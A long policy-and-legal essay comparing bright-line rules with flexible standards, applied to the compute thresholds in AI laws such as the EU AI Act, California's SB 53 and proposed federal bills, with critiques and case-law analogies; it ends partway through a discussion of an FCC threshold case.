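# Bright-line rules and flexible standards in the law of AI thresholds

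## Rules, standards and the compute thresholds in AI law

A compute threshold in an AI law is a set amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Developers of models above the threshold owe certain legal duties, and developers of models below it owe fewer or none. The European Union has set such a threshold, California and New York have set one ten times higher, and members of the US Congress have proposed federal ones. Critics call the numbers arbitrary, a complaint people have also made about speed limits, age cutoffs and tax brackets. Legal theorists analyze this complaint starting from the difference between a rule and a standard.

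### A speed limit and a duty to drive reasonably

A *rule* is a legal command whose content the lawmaker fixes before people act, such as "drive no faster than 65 mph". The police and the courts then only have to find out how fast the car was going. A *standard*, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", is a legal command whose content somebody settles afterwards. In this case, a judge or jury decides whether 70 mph was reasonable on that road on that evening. The 65 mph limit is also a *bright line*, meaning a rule that depends on one easily checked fact, usually a number.

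Lawmakers set a 65 mph speed limit to reduce danger to life, but danger is hard to measure in a passing car, so they limit speed as a *proxy*. A law that relies on a proxy can make two kinds of error. *Over-inclusion* means covering a case that does not raise the problem the rule was made for, such as an alert driver doing 75 on an empty, dry, straight highway. *Under-inclusion* means failing to cover a case that does raise the problem, such as a driver doing 60 in thick fog. Both errors are forms of misclassification.

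Changing the number trades one kind of misclassification for another. A 55 mph speed limit catches more of the dangerous drivers in fog than an 80 mph limit does, but it also catches more harmless drivers. To reduce both errors at once, the lawmaker has to find a proxy that tracks danger more closely or let someone judge the driving conditions in each case. A standard allows that judgment, but drivers learn what "reasonable" meant only after the event, from a judge who can also be wrong.

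Rules and standards are the two ends of a scale, and most law sits somewhere between them. "No faster than 65, and slower where conditions require it" combines a rule and a standard. "20 mph when children are present" is nearly a pure rule, but somebody still has to decide whether a teenager at a bus stop counts as a child. A standard can also become more like a rule as courts apply it. After a hundred cases about the same stretch of road, a local lawyer can say fairly exactly what speed is reasonable there. A single statute can also use a rule for one question and a standard for another. AI laws often use a number to determine which developers are covered, and words such as "reasonable" or "material" to define what those developers must do.

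### What 10^25 operations amount to

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has traveled. People often confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s).

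For language models there is a well-known approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and then only that part goes into the formula.)

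Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, just over. To pass 10^26 on the same number of tokens, the developer would need about a trillion parameters. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for a 2023 data-center chip, would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need 29 days, or more than nine months for 10^26.

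The two thresholds' exponents differ by only one, but one threshold is ten times the other. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites. At that pace, growth covers the tenfold gap in about a year and a half.

The formula covers only the main training run, or pre-training. According to the same article, there is no agreed standard for what else to count. The EU counts all compute used to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic training data. The developer of the 9 × 10^24 model above would therefore cross the EU's line by using another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on those two activities. California's law counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement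 learning and "other material modifications". The compute total thus depends on a legal definition, even though it looks easy to check. California's definition also contains a small standard, since somebody has to decide which modifications are material.

### The laws in force

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

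The EU AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the AI laws now in force. A model at 10^25 FLOP falls into the Act's top tier for general-purpose models, though its developer can contest the classification, and the European AI Office can place a model in that tier even if it used less compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, lists four duties for developers in the top tier: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. None of the four requires a regulator's permission before release, but mitigation and cybersecurity may require a developer to change the model or how it is run. Lighter duties, to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, begin at 10^23 FLOP.

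California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, sets one threshold for training compute and another for revenue. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

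Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

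A large frontier developer has to do all this and also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, responds to them and secures the model. It must include summaries of its risk assessments in each transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

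Two hypothetical companies show how the compute and revenue thresholds work together. A company with $2 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under these provisions. A startup with $100 million in revenue and a model at 1.2 × 10^26 must provide the short report and the incident reports, but not a framework. If the startup's revenue then grows past $500 million, the remaining duties apply from the following year, even if the model has not changed. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers above the revenue threshold. That is true of the framework requirement, but the reporting duties can also apply to developers below the threshold.

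SB 53 is unusually explicit about the harm for which its compute threshold is a proxy. The statute targets a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. The legislature also recognized that this bright-line rule could become under-inclusive, conceding in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then need further legislation.

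SB 53 does not directly restrict the release of models, since no official has to approve them. But a large developer must comply with the framework it has published, including any promise it made there to hold back a model with certain capabilities. It can change that promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, ended up with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, according to CSIS, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois followed in 2026 with S.B. 315. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, count both among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. The Illinois law is stricter on one point, because it requires developers to use third-party evaluators, while developers in California and New York need only disclose whether they used any.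 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch can count only models for which it has a compute estimate, so the true figures are probably higher, and developers have released many models since. Still, the count gives an idea of how much a tenfold change in the threshold alters a law's reach.

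### The federal bills

Congress has not enacted a compute threshold, but the figure of 10^26 recurs in the bills. In October 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a measure that would apply to any model above 10^26 operations and give the Secretary of Energy a role in revising the definition. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced and referred to committee on 23 July 2026.

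The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines the 10^26 line with two size tests, both covering the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The spending test matters because an AI company can spend billions before it earns much, and a revenue test like California's would miss it. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. Very large developers would also face a review by a licensed private body, which would judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard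 is about as open as "reasonable speed", but it applies only to companies that meet the numerical thresholds for compute, revenue and spending.

By December 2026 the debate had moved on to stronger measures. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. Sen. Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Three House members had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, on 19 November. The accompanying announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models but contained no compute figure.

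*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers in the three measures rather than their thresholds. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how they treat ordinary releases. MONITOR would create a licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside companies would test models before they are deployed, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

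### Why the duty matters as much as the number

The laws in force mostly require disclosure and reporting, with some duties to mitigate risk and keep models secure. MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act would also give the government a role in deciding whether a finished model reaches its users. A compute threshold that is tolerable in the existing laws can be hard to defend in these proposals.

Misclassifying a model does more harm when a compute threshold triggers stronger duties. Suppose a harmless model is trained with 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in SB 53. Under that law, a small developer spends a few days writing a page or two about languages and intended uses. Under a licensing law with the same threshold, the developer cannot release the model until a regulator agrees, and each month of waiting loses it revenue and keeps everyone else from using the model. Now suppose a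 dangerous model is trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. Under SB 53, the public loses a transparency report, and the state loses an incident report that the statute encourages but does not require for such models. Under the licensing law, the public loses the one check that might have kept the model off the market. A threshold of 10^26 may therefore be good enough for a reporting law but not for a licensing law.

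## The case that a compute line is arbitrary in a way other legal lines are not

In the summer of 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz went on a podcast and attacked the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, asking "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* quoted the remark along with his broader complaint that lawmakers wanted to limit "how much math you're allowed to do".

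Under SB 1047, a developer could have trained as large a model as it liked if it accepted the duties the bill attached to models above the line, so the bill did not limit anybody's math. But Horowitz had a point, because training compute measures what goes into a model, and a developer can put 10^26 operations into something wonderful. A law that uses compute as a proxy for danger will cover that model too.

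His example is awkward, though, because the same model may be both wonderful and dangerous. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 summary of the AI company's proposals for regulation, points out that the abilities that speed up drug discovery can also make it easier to develop dangerous viruses. A cautious regulator would especially want someone to test a model that could cure cancer. His remark is a stronger objection to a licensing law, under which patients would wait for the cure while officials decided.

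When Horowitz spoke, no publicly available model had reached 10^26 operations of training compute, so his question was hypothetical. Developers have since released several models that have.

People who call a compute threshold arbitrary may mean one of three things. They may mean that another number would have done just as well, which lawmakers can answer by moving the number. They may mean that the number goes out of date, which lawmakers can answer by revising it regularly. Or they may mean, as Horowitz did, that compute is the wrong thing to measure, and changing the number does not answer that objection.

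### Ball's argument from cost

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a more careful case in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in spring 2024. He borrows the idea of "legibility" from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Scott uses the word to describe how officials reduce something complicated to simple measures so that they can govern it. Compute made AI legible to governments that ChatGPT had caught off guard. Ball objects that compute will not keep AI legible for long, because compute is a cost.

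Ball compares a compute threshold with a threshold based on a bank's size. Dodd-Frank, the US banking law of 2010, treats larger banks differently from smaller ones. This gives a bank some reason to stay small, but banks generally want to grow, so the important ones end up above the line. A developer, by contrast, will build the same model with half the operations if it can, even without a law, because that saves money, and a threshold gives it one more reason. As developers economize, a fixed line stops catching models that it would once have caught, which is Ball's explanation of why compute thresholds become outdated.

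Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. But training it would have taken one-eighteenth of the compute only if Cohere had used the same amount of text, and developers often train small models on more text because they take less compute to run. He also reports a rumor that OpenAI had shrunk the versions of GPT-4 it served to customers by 80 to 90 percent, which would reduce the compute needed to run the model but not necessarily the compute needed to train it. A better example is a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that merges existing open models into a stronger one with very little new compute.

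Ball also grants that the leading developers want massive scale. When better methods reduce the compute they need, they tend to use the savings for a larger training run, which is why the compute behind notable models kept growing. A fixed line therefore keeps catching the leaders but misses the companies that follow them, which can reproduce the leaders' earlier results with much less compute.

Ball argues that lawmakers face a dilemma over whether to update the threshold. If they raise it to keep up with the frontier, the law becomes under-inclusive, because it covers only the largest companies, which in his view already take safety seriously, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities below the line. If they leave it at 10^26, the law becomes over-inclusive, because computing gets cheaper every year and much of the industry eventually crosses the line, including companies whose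 models are unremarkable by then.

In 2024, Ball opposed using compute to trigger regulation of the models themselves, but he wrote that reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels could stay, to give policymakers some peace of mind. His position was therefore closer to a disclosure law like SB 53 than one might expect.

Ball does not object to bright lines as such, either. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that regulation should depend on features of the company, such as its total yearly spending on AI research and development, instead of features of the model. A draft statute by Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly active users in the United States, averaged over twelve months. Companies want more users, just as banks want to grow. Research spending is harder to square with his earlier argument because, like compute, it is a cost.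 But a company that saves money on one model usually spends it on the next, so its yearly total can keep rising while the compute needed for any given capability falls.

### Whether compute measures danger at all

Sara Hooker, a scientist who then led Cohere's nonprofit research division, criticized compute thresholds in a July 2024 paper that SecurityWeek quoted. She found "no clear scientific support" for using them as a proxy for risk and wrote that, "as currently implemented", they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If she is right, Ball's dilemma hardly matters, because the threshold would sort models badly from the day the law took effect. Her phrase "as currently implemented" leaves room for a better-designed threshold.

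President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data such as DNA, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The drafters evidently thought that training on DNA could create more danger per operation than training on ordinary text. Setting a single compute threshold for all models assumes that this difference does not matter or that few such models exist.

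Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told SecurityWeek that the compute measure had emerged in "good faith" but was already becoming obsolete, as developers did more with smaller models. He also thought that a product's reach mattered. A modest model that millions of people use can affect society more than a huge experimental one, and training compute does not measure how many people use a model.

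van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, took this further on behalf of the human rights organization ARTICLE 19. Her main example is a risk-profiling algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It took little computing power, singled out people by characteristics such as dual nationality, and led to unjust debt collection and separated families. The harm was severe and no compute threshold would have caught it.

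However, this argument does not work against a law like SB 53. The Dutch algorithm did not raise the catastrophic risk for which California's threshold is a proxy, so leaving it out does not make the threshold under-inclusive for its purpose. Van der Geest is really arguing that lawmakers should also care about other harms, which they can address in other laws. The EU AI Act, for example, has separate rules for high-risk uses such as asylum and welfare decisions, and those rules do not depend on compute. Her stronger example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that she describes as matching much larger models with significantly less compute. If a smaller model has the same abilities, it presumably raises the same catastrophic risks.

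Supporters of the thresholds conceded part of this early on. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigned for SB 1047, accepted as "legitimate" the criticism that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their drafters wanted. He still considered compute roughly the best measure available, and thought its imperfection was a poor argument for having no regulation.

### Why 10^26 and not some other number

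The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, did give a reason for the number in a letter to Horowitz's firm. He described the threshold as a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. The publicly released models were all below 10^26, and developers had already tested them for hazardous capabilities.

This is a sensible reason, but an unusual one for a legal line. The 10^26 line marked roughly the limit of experience in 2024, and nobody had found that models become dangerous there. Once developers had built and tested models beyond it, the reason for that number began to lapse, whether or not those models turned out to be harmful. Wiener seems to have understood this, since he treated the figure as temporary and open to adjustment.

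Other thresholds in this field have varied considerably without any new measurement of harm to explain the differences. Europe chose a compute figure ten times lower than California's. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million before they passed it. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* mentioned a revenue cutoff on the order of $100 million as an example the company had discussed internally, and by June 2026 Anthropic was recommending $500 million. There may be good reasons for all these choices, such as sparing startups, but the record shows that a threshold could easily have been five or ten times different.

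### The fight over 10^25 in autumn 2026

The complaint about where the line is placed came up again in Washington in October 2026. On the 16th, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks was already skeptical of the bill's premise, having told CBS News in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

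David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models are now near 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. Sacks argued that the line would therefore burden smaller firms and independent developers with costs that large laboratories could absorb more easily.

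The proposal behind the bill has a second condition, which the EconoTimes report leaves out. Anthropic (2026) set out the recommended scope in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. A developer has to meet both of these criteria before any of the duties apply:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train; and
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

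A startup could earn $60 million from AI, spend $200 million on research and train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the June text, it would be above the compute line but have no duties. An independent developer with a small budget would be even further from being covered, so Sacks is wrong about small firms under that text.

He was responding to the October draft, however, and the two documents are not identical. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language." This suggests, but does not prove, that the draft kept the limit to large developers. Cimino added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted in law. If the limit was missing, Sacks's warning about startups was a fair reading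 of the bill.

Part of his argument still applies with the limit in place. A business software company might earn $600 million from AI products and use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that answers customers' questions. Under the June framework, it would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and run an extensive security program. A laboratory that used fifty times as much compute, 10^27 operations, would have to do the same. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so the burden would be greater for the software company.

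The word "eventually" in Sacks's post matters because AI companies can grow far faster than inflation, the measure Anthropic would use to adjust the revenue figure. A company that earns $50 million today and doubles its revenue each year will pass $500 million during the fourth year. The price of 10^25 operations will also keep falling. If every sizable AI company can afford them, the compute line will exclude hardly anyone, and coverage will depend almost entirely on company size. The law would then be close to the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

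Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about what the number is for. Sacks compares 10^25 with the largest models, so for him a good line marks the frontier and should rise with it. Anthropic bases its scope on the training requirements of "potentially dangerous models". If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. On that view, the frontier's move to 10^27 is no reason to raise the line, and there may be reason to lower it, since Anthropic concedes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. It suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense. Both sides therefore think that 10^25 may become outdated, Sacks because it would be too low and Anthropic because it would be too high.

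In June, Anthropic's remedy was to have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized the October draft as rigid, objecting that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stronger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were also angry that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that by 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the text.

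### What makes compute different from speed or age

The best version of the objection applies whatever number is chosen. Its proponents accept that a speed limit of 65 mph could have been 60 or 70, and that some 17-year-olds are more mature than some 19-year-olds. But a car at 65 mph carries the same energy as a car of the same weight did at that speed fifty years ago, and 18-year-olds differ little from one decade to the next. Researchers have compared speed and age with deaths and injuries for decades, and findings from one year were still useful in the next.

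Compute is an input, and what it yields changes every year. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for some dangerous capability each year, and that the capability takes exactly 10^26 operations when a legislature sets its threshold there. A year later it takes 5 × 10^25, so a model can have the capability and fall below the threshold. After three years it takes 1.25 × 10^25, and during the fourth year it drops below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. A speed limit would have the same problem if cars did as much damage at 33 mph next year as they do at 65 this year, and at 16 the year after.

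A driver who slows down to stay within the speed limit becomes less dangerous, as the lawmaker intended, but a developer who gets below a compute threshold by training more efficiently may still have the same model. This is the most damaging consequence of Ball's point about cost, because efforts to avoid the law and ordinary efforts to save money both weaken the connection between the amount of compute and the harm.

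Lawmakers also have no accident record they can use to correct a compute threshold. Police forces count crashes, so a badly chosen speed limit eventually shows up in the figures. SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, and lawmakers cannot wait for dozens of them to find out whether its threshold of 10^26 operations was too high.

### What would have to be true

For this argument to succeed, the yield of compute must change too irregularly, or legislatures must act too slowly, for the law to keep up. If methods halved the necessary compute every year, a statute could halve its threshold every year, much as Anthropic's proposal adjusts revenue for inflation. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes an early draft of the bill that also covered a smaller model if its developer could expect it to match the performance of a 10^26-operation model from 2024. That would have kept the line at a fixed level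 of ability while the compute needed to reach it fell, but somebody would have had to judge whether one model matched another, which can't be done by counting operations.

The objection that compute is only a proxy for danger depends on a stronger claim, that compute is poor at distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones even within a single year. If compute distinguishes them well at any given time and only becomes less accurate later, then Hooker's objection is only that the threshold goes out of date, which regular revision can address.

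The argument from falling training costs also depends on capabilities remaining dangerous as they become cheaper. If software companies have fixed the flaws that a 2026 model could exploit, and laboratories that make DNA to order have learned to screen their customers, a small firm that trains an equally able model in 2029 may threaten nobody. In that case, it could be right to keep the threshold where it is, or even raise it, although the same amount of compute now produces a much more capable model. Critics who point to falling training costs have shown that more people will be able to build yesterday's frontier model, but they still have to show that it will be dangerous by then.

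Finally, the comparison assumes that other legal lines are steady. Speed and age are the critics' best examples of this. But a tax bracket fixed in dollars starts at a lower real income each year as prices rise, and few people conclude that income is the wrong thing to tax.

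## The case that every legal line misclassifies someone

Defenders of compute thresholds usually admit that a line at 10^26 operations misclassifies some models. They argue that a speed limit also misclassifies some drivers, and a voting age misclassifies some teenagers, and that nobody knows how to draw a line that avoids this. If they are right, the objection that 10^26 is arbitrary applies to legal lines in general.

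### Why lawmakers have to pick a point

The argument has four steps:

1. The quantity that the law measures is continuous, or close to it. A car can travel at any speed, and a developer can use any amount of compute.
2. The law has to treat each case as in or out. A developer either owes a transparency report or does not.
3. Lawmakers therefore have to pick a point at which the treatment changes.
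4. Wherever they put it, two cases just on either side will hardly differ, yet the law will treat them differently.

Under SB 53, a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model, but one trained with 9.9 × 10^25 is not. The larger model took 2 percent more compute, which adds less than two days to a three-month training run. California could move its line to 1.05 × 10^26, but then a developer at 1.06 × 10^26 would have the same complaint, that its model is barely larger than one the definition leaves out.

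The sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle, helps explain why no cutoff is uniquely right. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But anyone who accepts both statements and keeps removing grains ends up calling a single grain a heap. "Tall", "mature" and "dangerous" work the same way, with clear cases at both ends and no obvious place where the word stops applying. Some philosophers, most prominently Timothy Williamson, think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap ends, but that nobody can know it. Others think there is no such number, and on either view a legislature can't find the exact point where a word like "dangerous" stops applying.

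Some numbers are still better than others despite the paradox. Three grains are not a heap, even if people disagree about 3,000. A legislature can defend 17, 18 or 21 as the start of adulthood, but not 6.

Danger may also rise in jumps rather than smoothly with compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. If the ability to design a pathogen appeared in a similar jump, lawmakers would have a good reason to put the line just below it. But performance on other tasks jumped at different amounts of compute, and some researchers think the jumps result from how the tests were scored, so this evidence does not identify a single amount of compute at which dangerous abilities appear together.

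The law can sometimes work by degrees instead of treating each case as in or out. When someone's income rises one dollar past the start of a tax bracket, the higher rate applies only to that dollar. The best-known judicial statement of the argument that every legal line misclassifies someone comes from a case in which the legislature could have used a graduated rule but chose a sharp line.

### A loan of 59 months and a loan of 60

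In the 1920s, Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100 of debt, but exempted debts that fell due within five years. The Louisville Gas and Electric Company wanted to record a deed securing $18,805,000 of thirty-year bonds. It paid the $37,610 tax under protest and sued to get it back. The company argued that the exemption violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

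In *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for the company. Justice George Sutherland pointed out for the majority that two loans could have the same amount, interest and security, yet one borrower would pay the whole tax and the other nothing, only because one loan ran for 60 months and the other for 59.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He wrote that when the law distinguishes night from day, or childhood from maturity, somebody has to fix a point, or courts have to settle one gradually through their decisions. On its own, the point seems arbitrary and could nearly as well be "a little more to one side or the other." But if there must be a line, and neither logic nor mathematics can fix it precisely, a court should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark."

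The argument also applies to standards, as Holmes's remark about gradual decisions implies. A jury deciding whether a driver's speed was reasonable must still answer yes or no, so its verdicts also draw a line.

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote his own dissent, with a long footnote listing numerical lines that the Court had already upheld. One law let only railroads less than 50 miles long heat their passenger cars with stoves, and another required fire inspections only for hotels with at least 50 rooms. Brandeis also traced the origin of Kentucky's five-year line. The state's tax commission had proposed exempting only loans due within three years. The House changed this to five, the Senate changed it back, the House refused to accept three, and the Senate gave way. Brandeis saw this bargaining as evidence that legislators had used their judgment. The revenue threshold in SB 53 similarly changed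 from $100 million to $500 million before the bill passed.

But the majority had a deeper objection than the difference between 59 months and 60. Sutherland accepted that Kentucky could charge more for longer loans. What he would not accept was the length of a loan as a reason to exempt some borrowers completely. A tax of 4 cents per $100 for each year of the loan would have cost the 59-month borrower 19.7 cents and the 60-month borrower 20 cents, and neither would have had much to complain about. (The company, with its thirty-year debt, would have paid six times as much as it did.)

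The dissenters answered this objection with facts about mortgages. Long loans usually took the form of bonds, and because tax assessors could not easily trace bond owners, these debts often escaped the state's property tax. Short loans were usually promissory notes to a named lender, who did pay the tax. Loan length was therefore a proxy for whether a debt would escape other taxes. If the proxy was right in most cases, Holmes wrote, a possible exception here and there would not make the law bad. This part of the defense depends entirely on how people in Kentucky borrowed money, not on the general argument about lines.

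### Why a rule has to be wrong sometimes

Holmes's argument explains errors close to a line, but rules also make errors far from it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). In one of his examples, a restaurant owner puts up a "No Dogs Allowed" sign after a dog bothers his customers. His purpose, which Schauer calls the rule's justification, is to spare customers annoyance. The rule generalizes from the fact that dogs in restaurants are often annoying. It keeps out a guide dog that would lie quietly under the table, and it does nothing about a screaming child. The guide dog is clearly a dog, so the error of excluding it doesn't arise from a borderline case.

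If the owner admitted every dog that would behave, he would be judging each animal by his purpose, and the sign would make no difference to who got in. Schauer argues that a rule works as a rule only if people follow it even in some cases where doing so does not serve its purpose. If they drop it whenever it gives the wrong answer, they are applying the purpose directly, and they lose whatever they hoped to gain by having a rule.

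Schauer thought that people should sometimes break rules. The restaurant owner, for example, should let in a police dog that is looking for a bomb. Schauer also thought that whether a rule is better than letting someone judge each case depends a lot on how much we trust that person.

His account applies to some AI models that Holmes's does not. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^26 operations on a failed training run and ends up with a useless model. The justification for covering it has to be that the law uses a rule, because the model is too far above California's line of 10^26 for anyone to argue that it hardly differs from a model on the other side. If a state official could exempt every harmless model above the line and include every dangerous one below it, developers would have to predict the official's judgment, and could learn very little from the threshold about whether the law covered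 their models.

### American courts and the complaint about lines

The US Supreme Court had moved much closer to Holmes by 1993, when it decided *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* A 1984 law required cable television operators to get a franchise from local government. It exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership or management, if their wires did not use a public right-of-way. Some companies put a satellite dish on one apartment building and ran wires to the buildings next door. If those buildings had different owners, the company needed a franchise, even if no wire crossed a street.

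The companies argued that Congress had no rational basis for caring who owned the buildings. A federal appeals court agreed after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was defending the law, said it knew of no policy reasons except those one of the judges had suggested.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a court must uphold an ordinary economic classification if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could justify it, even if those facts turn out to be wrong or Congress never had them in mind. Thomas then suggested two possible justifications. A single owner of several buildings can bargain for all the tenants, so they may need less protection. Where the buildings have different owners, the first company to install a dish can reach the next building for the price of a few feet of cable, which could give it a near-monopoly.

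The line in *Beach* depended on ownership rather than a number, but the U.S. Supreme Court also addressed line-drawing in general, describing the "precise coordinates" of a legislature's choice as "virtually unreviewable". Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, thought the test was "tantamount to no review at all", because it is hard to imagine a law that would fail it.

A compute threshold would almost certainly pass, because models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and a legislature could conceivably believe that more capable models are more dangerous. A developer might do better by arguing that a duty to publish reports burdens its freedom of speech, since courts can apply a stricter test to such laws. The satellite companies also raised a speech argument, which the Supreme Court left to the appeals court.

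An agency that sets a numerical threshold has to explain its choice. In *MCI WrldCom Inc v. FCC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered limits on what local telephone companies could charge long-distance companies for connecting calls. The FCC had decided to loosen these limits in any metropolitan area where competitors had installed equipment in enough of the local company's facilities, known as wire centers. For one type of service, a local company could get some relief when competitors had equipment in 15 percent of its wire centers and more at 50 percent.

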